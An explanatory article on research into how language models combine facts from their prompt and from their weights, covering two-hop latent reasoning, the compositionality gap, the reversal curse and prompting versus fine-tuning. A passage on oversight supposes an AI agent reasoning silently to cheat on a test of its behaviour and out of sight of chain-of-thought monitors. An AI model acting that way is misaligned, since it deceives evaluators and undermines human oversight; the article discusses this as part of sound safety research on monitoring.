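# Combining facts given in the prompt and facts stored in a language model's weights

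## Two places a fact can be held, and what it means to combine two facts

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can get a fact from its prompt or from its weights. The prompt, also called the context, is the text available to the model when it answers. The weights are billions of numbers set during training that stay fixed while the model answers. Many questions require combining two facts, and models are much better at this when both facts are in the prompt than when both have to come from the weights.

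In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) trained models on invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in the city of Showing. They then asked the models in which city Russ's spouse was born. They invented the facts so that no model could have learned the answer before the experiment. Anyone who can see both facts written down will answer "Showing", and so will a capable model with both in its prompt.

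### Tokens, layers and weights

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. These lists pass upward through a stack of blocks, 32 of them in the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3. Each block has two main parts. The attention layer moves information between tokens, so the numbers for "spouse" in the question can include information from "Hay" in an earlier sentence. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer transforms each token separately, and MLP layers seem to hold much of the model's knowledge about the world. At the top of the stack, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. One run through the stack is called a forward pass, and it uses each block once, in a fixed order. To write a sentence, the model repeatedly adds one token to the text and runs another forward pass on the longer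 text.

Training sets the weights. The model predicts the next token of a text, and training adjusts the weights slightly so that the actual next token would have been more probable. Pretraining, the first and by far the largest round of training, uses an enormous amount of text. Fine-tuning is later training on a small set of text. Someone who wants a model to know about Russ can therefore either put the sentence in every prompt or fine-tune the model on it.

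A sentence in the prompt is there word for word, and attention can reach any part of it. Fine-tuning changes the weights so that the model gives "Hay" a high probability after the words "Russ is married to", but the weights contain no sentence about Russ. Calling this a stored fact means only that the model can produce it when the prompt doesn't state it.

### One hop, two hops and the entity in between

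"Who is Russ married to?" is a one-hop question, since one fact answers it. "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" is a two-hop question. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, write each fact as a triplet of subject, relation and object, which gives (Russ, spouse, Hay) and (Hay, birth city, Showing). If a relation is a function from subject to object, the two-hop answer is one function applied to the output of another:

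birth city(spouse(Russ)) = birth city(Hay) = Showing

Hay is the bridge entity, meaning both the answer to the first hop and the subject of the second. Hay's name does not appear in the question, which uses the phrase "Russ's spouse" instead.

The order of the hops matters, because a model can't look up Hay's birthplace until "Hay" is available. Other questions need two facts in no particular order. To answer "What is the age at which Euler died plus the atomic number of uranium?", a model can recall both numbers side by side and add them. Ryan Greenblatt tested both kinds of question in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026), requiring an immediate answer each time. Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 86.7% of the addition questions right and 46% of the two-hop questions. The two sets draw on somewhat different facts, so the comparison is rough, but recalling two facts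 is evidently not the whole difficulty of a two-hop question.

When a model answers a two-hop question without writing out any steps, any combining of the facts has to happen inside the model, which is called latent composition. The alternative is a chain of thought. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) defined this in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* as a series of intermediate reasoning steps in natural language that lead to the final output. They got models to produce these steps by showing them a few worked examples.

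For the question about Russ, the chain of thought is the single step "Russ is married to Hay," which takes one lookup in the weights. Once the model has written this sentence, "Hay" is part of the input to the next forward pass. The recalled fact is now a fact in the prompt, and only the one-hop question of where Hay was born remains.

There is a statistical reason to expect this to help. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, give the example "What is the climate of France's capital?" Encyclopedia articles on countries name the capital, and articles on cities describe the climate, but an article on France rarely describes the climate of Paris. A model trained on such text gets good evidence about each link and almost none about the two ends together. If A is the starting point, C the answer and B the bridge, and if B carries everything A has to tell about C, then

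P(C | A) = Σ<sub>B</sub> P(C | B) · P(B | A)

A model can learn both factors on the right from the training text, but not a direct estimate of the quantity on the left. Prystawski and colleagues proved, for an idealized model trained only on neighboring pairs in a chain of variables, that going through the intermediate variables gives a less biased estimate than estimating the last variable directly. They then trained small transformers on artificial data and found that intermediate steps helped only when the training samples were local in this way. If the two facts arrived in different documents, "Russ" and "Showing" are in the same position as France and its capital's climate.

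Written reasoning could help because of the words themselves or because the model gets extra forward passes while writing them. Wei and colleagues had models print a row of dots in place of the reasoning, and on math word problems this did about as well as no reasoning at all. Putting the reasoning after the answer did no better. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024), GPT-4 was told to work through the same steps but print only asterisks for the results, and the benefit again disappeared. This pattern does not hold entirely for newer models. Greenblatt found that a meaningless count from 1 to 300 after the question raised Gemini 3 Pro from 46% to 60% on two-hop questions, so extra passes can now help even when they put no bridge entity into the text.

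Where the facts are held is a separate matter from whether the model writes out its steps, but the field's terminology tends to blur the two. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, uses "out-of-context reasoning" for any conclusion whose reasoning steps do not appear in the text. The term therefore covers a model that reads both sentences about Russ and Hay and answers "Showing" without writing any steps, even though both facts were in its context. Written and unwritten reasoning can also work together. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) points out that a model that can do two hops within each written step could in principle reason twice as deep as a model that can do only one, using a chain of the same length.

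### The possible cases

With written steps set aside, what varies is where each of the two facts is and, for stored facts, how they got there.

| "Russ is married to Hay" | "Hay was born in Showing" | What an immediate answer takes |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Prompt | Finding both sentences and following the shared name |
| Prompt | Weights | Reading "Hay" in the text, then recalling a birthplace |
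| Weights | Prompt | Recalling "Hay", then finding the sentence about Hay |
| Weights | Weights, learned from the same document | Two recalls, or a direct link from "Russ" to "Showing" |
| Weights (pretraining) | Weights (pretraining), separate documents | Two recalls, the second depending on the first |
| Weights (fine-tuning) | Weights (fine-tuning), separate documents | The same, with both facts new |
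| Weights (one stage of training) | Weights (the other stage), separate documents | The same, with one fact new and one old |

The same-document case has its own row because the model may not need a bridge there. If both sentences are in one document, "Showing" comes a few words after "Russ", so training can teach the model to predict "Showing" directly from "Russ". When the documents are separate, "Russ" predicts only "Hay". For real facts from pretraining, we often can't know which case applies, because nobody can reliably search a whole pretraining corpus for every passage that mentions both ends of a chain.

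A chain of thought moves a question from one row to another. Once the model has written "Russ is married to Hay", the first fact is in the prompt, even if it started in the weights, and only the second still has to come from the weights.

Having both facts in the prompt, as in the top row, helps a model that has already learned to chain them, but even this case is not easy for every model. *Physics of Language Models* reports pretraining runs tested on a two-hop question about birth years, designed to be about as simple as possible. Most of the models stayed near random guessing. Only the largest, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text, began to do better, and most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of background text surrounded the facts.

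### What a fair test needs

Suppose a model answers the question about Russ's spouse with "Oslo". This could be a failure to combine two facts, or the model may never have learned that Hay was born in Showing. The test therefore has to include both one-hop questions, and the two-hop question counts only if the model gets both of them right. In *Composition Collapse* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, passed this check in only 21.8% of cases when invented facts were given in its prompt. Without the check, a tester could have mistaken many errors in reading the prompt for failures to combine facts. The model also failed the two-hop question in 88.9% of the cases that passed. The stored-fact part of the study leaves out invented facts, because a model that never trained on them has no stored facts to combine.

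The one-hop questions also help in interpreting correct two-hop answers. In *MoreHopQA* (2024), GPT-4 answered the two-hop question correctly but failed at least one of its component questions in 28.7% of cases. A model that answers "Showing" without knowing who Russ's spouse is, or where Hay was born, probably didn't reach the answer by combining those two facts.

A model can also get answers right by guessing. If the fictional world has ten cities, one guess in ten will be right. Greenblatt wrote his questions so that always giving the most common answer would score under 5%. Balesni and colleagues measured the loss, which goes up as the model gives the correct answer a lower probability, and compared it with the loss on the same answers shuffled among the questions. If the model gives "Showing" no more probability for Russ than it gives a city from another couple's story, it hasn't combined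 the facts. This measure is more sensitive than counting right answers, because a model that did slightly better than this would have a lower loss well before it got any answers right.

Shortcuts, which let a model answer without combining the two facts, are the hardest thing to exclude. The test chains in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) include one from the Eiffel Tower to France to Paris, which asks for the capital of the country where the tower stands. Because the tower is in Paris, a model can answer correctly by associating the two names, without using France. Other shortcuts are less obvious. Greenblatt avoided phrases like "the 17th US president" because that wording introduces Andrew Johnson so often that the first hop hardly counts as one. A model may also have memorized the answer to the whole question from a quiz page.

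Invented facts, like those about Russ and Hay, rule out nearly all of this. But a model has to learn them through fine-tuning, and facts learned that way may behave differently from facts learned in pretraining. Balesni and colleagues warn that real facts can make a model look better at composing than it is, and that invented facts can make it look worse. No single design avoids both problems, so comparing designs gives better evidence.

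### The compositionality gap

The question in its present form goes back to 2022, when Press and colleagues, in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*, tested OpenAI's GPT-3 family on two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts. The compositionality gap is the share of two-hop questions a model gets wrong among those where it gets both component questions right:

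gap = 1 − (both hops and the two-hop question right) / (both hops right)

A model that knows 100 such pairs of facts and combines 60 of them has a gap of 40%. Press and colleagues found that the gap did not shrink as the GPT-3 models got bigger. According to *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024), single-hop accuracy rose faster with size than two-hop accuracy.

That finding was about models that are now very old. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured the gap again and found that it does fall with model size, from 72% in the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% in the largest. Most of the improvement came at the smaller sizes, and there was none between the 70-billion-parameter model and the instruction-tuned 405-billion-parameter model. These figures are not directly comparable with those for GPT-3, because they average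 over four tasks and only two of those are about facts (one of the others is finding a word's antonym and translating it into Spanish).

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* tests three models of between one and two billion parameters on 20 chains each. The models recalled almost all of the individual facts but combined them correctly in only a little over half of the chains. Their typical mistake was to give the bridge as the answer, such as "Denmark" for the capital of Hamlet's country. The same mistake with Russ would be to name "Hay" as the city.

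A gap measured only on stored facts doesn't show whether a model is bad at composing facts in general or only at composing them from memory. Separating the two requires asking the same kind of question with the facts in the prompt and with the facts left to memory. Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) did this in *ImplicitHop*, using chains of facts from Wikidata, a public database, and three large open models (DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron) that answered without written steps. They first removed chains whose ends were directly linked in the database. For the memory condition, they then dropped every chain in which a model missed even one fact. For the prompt condition, they gave every entity an invented name and mixed in 16 decoy chains with the same relations, so that a model had to follow the right names from the start. All three models answered 100% of the two-hop questions correctly with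 the facts in the prompt, but between 37% and 64% from memory.

So these models have no trouble with two hops when the prompt gives the facts as plain sentences, but the form of the facts matters. When Detkov and colleagues gave the same models a random network of 50 to 60 points as a bare list of connections, the models named a direct neighbor of a given point at least 99% of the time, but a point exactly two steps away only 9% to 40% of the time.

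## The same two facts taught separately, taught together, or placed in the prompt

Detkov and colleagues compared real facts in the weights with renamed ones in the prompt, so the facts differed in more than their location. Balesni and colleagues used the same kind of invented fact throughout and changed only how the model got it. They trained a model on the two facts in separate documents, trained it on both in one document, or put both in the prompt without training it on them.

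They wanted to know whether people can rely on written reasoning to oversee AI systems. If a model has to write out its reasoning to complete a complicated task, someone who reads the text can catch a harmful plan. But the plan may never appear in the text if the model can reason just as well without writing anything out. Joining two facts is about the simplest reasoning on which to test whether it can.

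### Separate documents

Balesni and colleagues made up 693 triplets, each with a person, that person's spouse and the city where the spouse was born. The names are odd because they picked words that Llama 3 reads as single tokens, so every answer is one token long. For each triplet they wrote four question-and-answer pairs, two of which are the one-hop questions. The other two both ask where the person's spouse was born, but one has a step-by-step answer ("The person Russ is married to, Hay, was born in Showing") and the other has just the city.

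For 450 of the triplets, the model trained on all four pairs. For the other 243 it trained only on the one-hop pairs, and the two-hop questions were the test. With 30 paraphrases of everything, the training set came to

(450 × 4 + 243 × 2) × 30 = 68,580 question-and-answer pairs.

The 450 complete triplets gave the model practice, without which it might have failed simply because it had never seen this sort of question answered immediately. But a model can also do well on those 450 by memorizing 450 cities, so only the other 243 count as evidence of whether it can combine the facts.

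Each pair was a separate training document, and no document about the 243 test couples contained both "Russ" and "Showing". However, every document began with a note that the questions were about characters from the "Spouses" saga, which gave the model at least a hint that the facts belonged together.

Four models went through this training: Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. Afterwards their recall of the single facts was close to perfect. That alone would not prove much, because the one-hop test reused questions from training. But all four models also did well on the new two-hop questions when they could write out the step, and for this they had to use the facts in a sentence they had never trained on. (GPT-4o did worse here than the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Balesni and colleagues call this odd and suspect OpenAI's fine-tuning service.)

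When the models had to name the city immediately, their accuracy was at chance, which is very low in this test. For the open models, Llama and Qwen, the experimenters restricted answers to cities that were correct for some test question, so a random guess would be right about once in 243 tries if each couple had its own city. The prompt also included 20 worked examples, so the models are very unlikely to have misunderstood the task.

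The failure is therefore quite specific to answering immediately. With the same weights and the same facts, the model usually named the right city if it wrote "Hay" first. It had trained on 13,500 examples of each format (450 triplets in 30 paraphrases), but only what it learned from writing out the intermediate name carried over to new couples.

Balesni and colleagues then retrained Llama without the step-by-step examples, and again without any two-hop examples. It recalled the single facts equally well, but its step-by-step answers got much worse, so some of its earlier success came from having seen how to write out the intermediate step. Its immediate answers were no better than chance with every training set.

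### What the loss adds to the accuracy

The loss can show partial learning that the accuracy misses. For a one-token answer it is

loss = −ln(probability the model gives to the correct answer)

Suppose training raised the probability of "Showing" from 1 in 400 to 1 in 20, while another city had a probability of 1 in 10. The model would still answer wrongly, so its accuracy would stay at zero, but its loss would fall from 6 to 3.

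A falling loss isn't enough by itself, though, because a model learns during training that the answers are cities from the saga, which makes all of those cities more probable, right or wrong. The shuffled answers become more probable by the same amount, so any remaining difference between the correct and shuffled answers has to come from knowing which city goes with which person.

For Llama and Qwen there was practically no difference at any point in training. *The Two-Hop Curse* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024), the first version of the paper, plots Llama's losses on a scale from 5.4 to 6.4. A loss of 6 means a probability of about 1 in 400, roughly what a model would assign to the right answer if it were guessing among a few hundred cities. Llama's output therefore gave no sign that it was even close to identifying where Russ's spouse was born.

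This evidence has two gaps. Balesni and his coauthors could not compute the loss for OpenAI's models, so they have only accuracy for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the models where one might most expect partial learning. The loss also measures only the model's final output. A model could recall "Hay" in its middle layers, get no further, and still have a loss at chance.

### One document

Balesni and colleagues next put both facts about each couple in the same training document and changed nothing else. The model learned to answer "Tell me about Russ" with "Russ is married to Hay. Hay was born in Showing." They ran this experiment on Llama with three different random seeds.

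Llama could now answer some of the two-hop questions immediately. The paper plots the accuracies as bars without printed values and calls them "non-zero". This is a real change, since chance is well under 1%, but it is a much weaker result than the near-perfect recall of single facts.

But the model may not have combined the two facts. Balesni and colleagues suggest that training on both facts in the same document can instead create a direct link from "Russ" to "Showing".

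A model learns to predict later words from earlier ones, and usually can't recall the association in reverse (the "reversal curse"). If this explanation is right, training on a document that gave Hay's birthplace first and Russ's marriage second would create no link from "Russ" to "Showing", and immediate answers should fall back to chance. The experiment did not test this because it always gave the facts in the opposite order.

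It did test what happens when other text separates the two facts, as it often does in real documents. In one variant, the model read about Russ's marriage to Hay, then that Russ is 1m 75cm tall and loves bouldering, that Hay is slightly taller, and that they often go climbing together, and finally where Hay was born. In another, the document listed several couples' marriages and then all the spouses' birthplaces, so facts about other people came between Russ's marriage and Hay's birthplace.

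| How Llama learned the two facts | Immediate two-hop accuracy | Loss compared with shuffled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Separate documents | Chance | The same |
| One document, facts side by side | Above chance | Better |
| One document, details about the couple in between | About as good as side by side | Better |
| One document with 3 other couples | Lower, but above chance | Better |
| One document with 10 other couples | Chance | Better |

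Adding more text about Russ and Hay reduced accuracy only slightly, but adding facts about other couples reduced it a lot. With ten other couples the accuracy was gone, and the only evidence that the model had learned anything about the pairing was its loss. Balesni and colleagues take this remaining advantage in loss as a sign that the model still learned some two-hop reasoning.

That seems too generous. Suppose a model had learned only which cities appear in the same document as Russ. With three other couples in the document, it would choose among four cities and be right a quarter of the time, with a loss of about 1.4. With ten other couples, it would be right one time in eleven, with a loss of about 2.4. Both losses are far better than 6, and neither requires knowing who Russ's spouse is. The shuffled answers can't rule this out, because most of them are cities from other documents. It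 would be better to check the model's wrong answers. If it names the cities of other couples in Russ's document as often as it names Showing, it has learned which names appear together but nothing about marriages or births.

Teaching a model two facts in the same document lets it answer the two-hop question, but this result is weak evidence that the model reaches the answer in two hops.

### The prompt

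In the last condition, Balesni and colleagues did no fine-tuning. They put the facts about eleven couples (the couple in question and ten distractors from the test set) into Llama's prompt, shuffled the 22 sentences, and asked for the city without any reasoning. In the example they print, the sentence about Hay's birthplace comes before the one about Russ's marriage.

Llama again got some of the answers right, but its accuracy should be compared with the 9% it would get by naming one of the eleven cities at random. This result is cleaner in another way, because the weights contained nothing about these couples and so could not already link "Russ" to "Showing". The sentences were also in random order, so the model could not rely on the city coming right after the spouse's name. To do better than guessing among the cities in the prompt, it had to use the name that the two sentences share.

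How well this works depends on the model. The large models that Detkov and colleagues tested made no mistakes with facts in the prompt, but the small Qwen2.5-7B mostly failed in *Composition Collapse*. Llama 3 8B is much closer in size to Qwen2.5-7B than to the large models.

### Why the three conditions might differ

Balesni and colleagues suggest that the task is easier with facts in the prompt because the model can attend to both sentences at once and doesn't have to retrieve anything from its MLP layers. For facts taught in one document, they suggest the direct association as the explanation. Neither explanation accounts for why the model fails so completely to combine separately stored facts, even though it can recall each one.

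They guess that the trouble lies with the bridge entity, here "Hay", which links the two facts. When the model learns "Russ is married to Hay", training shapes the internal state that produces "Hay" as the next token. When it learns "Hay was born in Showing", it starts from "Hay" as a word it has just read. To answer a two-hop question without writing the intermediate step, the model has to look up Hay's birthplace from the state it built to produce "Hay", and training on single facts doesn't require that state to match the one it forms when reading "Hay". Writing out the step avoids the mismatch because the model then reads "Hay" as a word.

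This explanation fits the results from Experiment 1 well, but Balesni and colleagues present it as speculation. They tried to fix the failure by controlling which layers stored each fact and by training the model to represent the bridge, but neither worked. To their surprise, the same Llama model could sometimes combine a new fact with one from pretraining. If a mismatch at the bridge blocks all silent composition of separately learned facts, it should have blocked that too.

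### From a "curse" to "lessons"

That last result changed the paper. In the first version, of November 2024, Balesni and colleagues had named the failure the "two-hop curse", after the reversal curse, and suggested that it might be a fundamental limitation of language models. Besides the invented facts, they had also tested nine leading models of the time on real ones. The models got nothing right in more than half of the question categories when they had to answer immediately, but had at least some success in most categories when they wrote out the steps. Balesni and colleagues suspected that the correct immediate answers came from facts that had appeared together in pretraining. They concluded in the abstract that language models "lack a general capability for latent multihop reasoning".

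The 2025 revision has the same 693 triplets and chance-level result. It adds the experiment in which one fact is new and the other comes from pretraining, where Llama answered about 20% of the two-hop questions immediately. The first fact of each pair was invented for the experiment, so no document could have contained both facts and the model could not have memorized the answer. One clear success of this kind is enough to refute the claim that models lack the ability. The abstract now describes models as "undeniably capable of latent two-hop reasoning", and the title is now *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*.

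The 2025 version of the paper also softened the interpretation of the same-document and prompt results. The 2024 version stated that two-hop reasoning is limited to knowledge that people have already put in one place, while the 2025 version stated only that such knowledge is easier to combine. No measurement from Experiment 1 had turned out wrong, but the experiment tested facts that a model learns in a short round of fine-tuning, and the first version had overgeneralized the result to language models in general.

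The old name is still in use. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) applies it to questions that combine a new fact with an old one, the case that led Balesni and his coauthors to drop the name.

The "lessons" in the new title are that real facts can produce spurious successes and invented facts can produce spurious failures. In their test on real facts, Balesni and colleagues threw out questions that a model could answer with the starting entity or the first relation missing. This removes questions a model can guess from part of the wording, but not those whose answers it has memorized. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt cites the warning about spurious successes when presenting a new set of questions about real facts.

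An artificial experiment can produce a spurious failure. In the training data for the test couples, Hay occurs in exactly two facts, as Russ's spouse and as someone born in Showing. A real person in a pretraining corpus may appear in thousands of passages, sometimes as the answer to a question and sometimes as its subject. A model might need that variety before it can use a fact without writing it out. Balesni and colleagues have a partial reply. The reversal curse appears in both pretrained and fine-tuned models, so the two kinds of training seem to store facts in similar ways, at least in that respect. But their own experiment with mixed facts suggests that the similarity is limited.

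Balesni and colleagues are cautious about the safety question too. An agent that wanted to cheat on a test of its behavior would have to reason about the test, and the facts it needed might well be in its prompt, where models can combine facts without writing out their reasoning. A model's failure to combine two stored facts about invented couples therefore gives little reassurance about that case. They recommend testing oversight directly, by having agents attempt whole tasks while a second model reads their chain of thought and tries to catch misbehavior.

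## Prompting and fine-tuning compared on the same body of facts

Several experiments have used whole collections of documents instead of pairs of facts. Researchers fine-tuned a model on a collection or put the collection in the prompt, then asked questions that the documents answer only indirectly. Some of these questions require two facts, like the one about Russ's spouse, but the best-known failure on indirect questions occurs when only one fact is needed.

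### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on sentences about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'." The model could then often answer when asked who Daphne Barrington was, but it did not name her when asked who directed "A Journey Through Time". The reversal curse is the failure of models trained on "A is B" to learn "B is A".

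The training data had three groups of 30 facts, with 30 paraphrases of each fact. One group always put the name before the description, and another always put the description first. The third gave both orders, in separate documents, so that the model could learn that such sentences work in either direction. On new questions in the trained order, the largest GPT-3 model got 96.7% right when the answer was a name and 50.0% when it was a description, since descriptions are harder to reproduce exactly. When the questions reversed the order of the same facts, its accuracy fell to 0.1% and 0.0%, respectively. The model gave the right name no higher probability than a random one, so it had not even partly learned the reverse. The result was the same with other models and with a much larger training set. Models can easily reverse a fact when the sentence stating it is in the prompt.

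A reversed question needs only one lookup, with no bridge entity. So stored facts can be hard to use even when there is nothing to combine, and part of the difficulty of two-hop questions may have little to do with the number of hops.

The reversal curse probably affects real facts too. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name him as her son. Berglund and colleagues call this evidence tentative, because they could not check how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training text, and because OpenAI may have trained the model to withhold information about private people. Llama-1 models, which had no such training, showed the same asymmetry.

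The likely cause is next-token prediction. The sentence about Daphne Barrington trains a model to produce the description after the name, but not the name after the description. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, 2024) therefore trained models on every text twice, once forwards and once with the word order reversed but names left intact. These models did much better on reversed questions.

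Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, looked at what such remedies change inside a model. They hid parts of each sentence during training and had models fill them in, which sometimes meant predicting the name from the description. Google's Gemma-3 4B then got 45.0% of the reversed celebrity questions right, and BERT-Large, an older model that reads in both directions, got 86.4%. When training never hid the name, both scored zero. The models' internal states for a fact and its reverse stayed far apart, and a simple classifier could not reliably distinguish a fact paired with its reverse from a fact paired with another fact. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models probably stored a fact and its reverse as separate entries, though the classifier could detect only linear relationships.

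### Whole collections, in the weights or in the prompt

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared prompting and fine-tuning on several sets of invented facts. They fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on each set and, separately, put the set in the model's prompt. For the largest sets, they included only a random eighth of the documents in the prompt, because the documents repeated many facts and the model did worse with very long prompts.

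The model's answer was whichever of several statements it assigned the highest probability. The prompt did not list these options, but the model only had to assign the right statement a higher probability than the wrong ones, which is easier than producing the answer unaided.

In the reversal curse test on celebrities, the model had to pick the right name over three wrong ones. With the facts in the prompt, it got nearly all the reversed questions right. After fine-tuning, it got almost none right, although guessing would give 25%. The training data also contained other celebrities whose names came after their descriptions. The model had learned that these names tend to come last, so it picked them whatever the question was.

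A second set had a hundred comparisons between nonsense words, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". The model had to prefer "glon are less dangerous than femp" to "glon are more dangerous than femp". Prompting still did better than fine-tuning, but by a smaller margin. Nonsense words seem to make long prompts harder to use, since replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense also considerably lowered the model's score on the celebrity set.

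The 69 syllogisms are closer to two-hop questions. "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon" together imply that all troff are yomp, with glon as the bridge. Each syllogism had six possible conclusions ("all", "some" or "no", in either direction). Fine-tuning did better than chance, and prompting did much better. But each training example contained both premises, as in the one-document condition of Balesni and colleagues, so the fine-tuned model could do fairly well by association. Lampinen and colleagues point out that association gives the right conclusion for some kinds of syllogism and the wrong one for most.

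The largest set described a hierarchy of 110 categories of animals and objects. Its structure came from the real world, but nonsense words replaced the nouns, adjectives and verbs, so that dogs became "gruds", mammals "abmes" and warm-blooded "rony". The facts were spread over 2,200 short encyclopedia-like documents. The wrong answer options were true of some other category, so the model could not identify the right one just by picking a word that suited that type of sentence.

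Prompting did slightly better than fine-tuning even on rephrased versions of facts in the training documents. It did considerably better on reversals ("abmes include gruds") and on two-step inferences (gruds are abmes, abmes are rony, so gruds are rony). But fine-tuning alone also beat chance on reversals here, which it did not do with the celebrities. Having learned that eagles have wings gives a model some help in deciding whether eagles are birds, even if it never learned the sentence in that direction.

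For some held-out categories, the documents stated only the larger category each belonged to, and the questions asked for everything that follows from that fact. Fine-tuning did poorly on these categories, and prompting did only slightly better. Document sampling may partly explain the prompting result, because the prompt contained only an eighth of the collection and a category with one fact was the most likely to be left out entirely.

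Prompting also lost its advantage with a smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, which did worse on some questions with the documents in its prompt than after fine-tuning. A large prompt also hurt performance in a very small test in *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026). The model answered 6 of 19 two-hop questions with 500 facts about drugs in its prompt, but 15 when a database supplied only the facts it needed. *Do Language Models Robustly Acquire New Knowledge?*, which uses invented networks of facts, finds that prompting gets worse as questions require more complex reasoning.

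### Training on conclusions drawn in the prompt

If a model reasons better about documents in its prompt, it can use that ability to prepare its own training data. Lampinen and colleagues did this in four steps:

1. They gave a model each sentence separately and asked for rephrasings and reversals. From "trillips are taller than zax" it could write "zax are shorter than trillips".
2. They put the whole training set in the prompt, followed by one document, and asked for everything that follows from that document together with the others.
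3. They added these statements to the original documents and split the longer texts into single sentences.
4. They fine-tuned the model on the result and tested it without any documents in the prompt.

Splitting matters because a model learns little from a statement that the preceding text makes easy to predict, as when a document states a fact and then rephrases it.

The remedy raised fine-tuning to about the level of prompting on the celebrities, and above it on the nonsense comparisons, the syllogisms and many of the hierarchy questions. It also helped Flash-8B, but the held-out categories remained hard.

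A model can learn more from fine-tuning on its own inferences than it can work out from the documents in its prompt. One reason could be that it had room to write out its inferences when it produced the training data, while the prompting test measured its immediate preference. Lampinen and colleagues suggest another reason, that fine-tuning makes the nonsense words more familiar to the model.

This makes fine-tuning more useful, but it isn't evidence that a model can combine stored facts. If the training data now says that gruds are rony, the model can answer the question by recalling that one fact, because the two original facts were combined earlier, when both were in the prompt.

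The remedy was also less reliable for procedures than for facts. Lampinen and colleagues invented a variant of differentiation and trained the model on eight worked examples. Adding comments that named the type of each expression helped when a program wrote the comments, but not when a language model did.

### What training leaves unused

*Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025), a second paper from the same group, gives a more general account of these failures. The name comes from experiments on rats in the first half of the twentieth century. A rat that is neither hungry nor thirsty ignores the food and water it passes in a maze. If it returns when hungry, it goes quickly to the food, so it must have learned where the food was before it had any use for it.

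Lampinen and colleagues argue that training a model to answer one question about a text mostly fails to store the answers to other questions about it in the weights. Training changes the weights to make the answer to the first question more probable. Nothing in the training example pushes them to encode the answer to a different question, even if the model could answer it with the text in its prompt.

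For example, a model trained on the sentence "Plato taught Aristotle" to answer "Who did Plato teach?" can answer that question whether or not the sentence is in its prompt. But it can answer "Who taught Aristotle?" only when the sentence is in the prompt. The information needed for the second question is latent, meaning that the model has learned it but can't use it to answer the question from training alone.

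Researchers trained transformers from scratch to control everything the models had learned. One training set contained 20,000 facts about invented entities, along with the reverse of all but 200 of them. Even with these 19,800 examples, the model got almost none of the remaining 200 reversals right.

Another test used 4,096 codebooks, each with its own code for the same 40 symbols. Training included the full definition of every codebook and many encoded messages, but for some codebooks the messages left out certain symbols altogether. The model could afterwards recite the definitions, including those symbols, and could encode the symbols when the definition was in its prompt. Without the definition in the prompt, it almost always failed to encode them. Encoding from memory, like answering a two-hop question, requires the model to recall something and use it immediately.

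Then they added retrieval by putting a relevant training document in the prompt, usually among irrelevant ones, during both training and testing. Accuracy on the reversals and codebooks rose from near zero to a high level. Irrelevant documents alone did not help, and neither did training on more text at each step.

The models also needed practice in using their prompts. An eighth of the training examples for reversals contained both a fact and its reverse. Without these examples, a model with the right document in its prompt got only about 12% of the held-out reversals right. The figure for codebooks was about 6%.

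Retrieval helped less in more complicated settings. On a larger version of the nonsense hierarchy, the models could answer many questions by association, without retrieval. When the experimenters removed most of the associative cues, scores fell and retrieval gave a modest advantage. In a maze with 20 objects, agents practiced finding 15 and then had to find the other 5. Agents that could retrieve earlier runs did better than those that couldn't, but much worse than on the objects they had practiced.

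Lampinen and colleagues argue from this that AI systems need something like episodic memory, the memory of particular experiences. A long-standing theory in cognitive science holds that the brain combines fast storage of single episodes with slow learning of general knowledge, and that the fast system can record new events without disturbing the knowledge stored in the slow one. They also propose that episodic memory is useful because recalling an episode brings back all of its details, including those that didn't matter at the time, whereas general knowledge keeps mainly what past tasks required. Retrieving a document into the prompt likewise gives a model all of the document's details. Unlike training on inferences, it doesn't require guessing in advance which conclusions will be needed.

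They don't claim that weights never generalize or that retrieval is the only solution, and they acknowledge that they avoided the problem of finding the right document. That problem is serious for two-hop questions. A search for "Russ's spouse" can find the document about Russ's marriage, but nothing in the question identifies the one about Hay's birthplace, so the system would have to read the first document and then search again.

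### Invented news and self-written questions

Most of these experiments used nonsense or bare facts. For *New News*, Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025) wrote 75 plausible news items about mathematics, coding, discoveries, records and events, with five multiple-choice questions on each. In one item, mathematicians have defined the "addiplication" of x and y as (x + y) · y, and the model has to work out the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is (3 + 4) · 4 = 28. Such questions mostly require combining one new fact with knowledge already stored in the model's weights, such as arithmetic.

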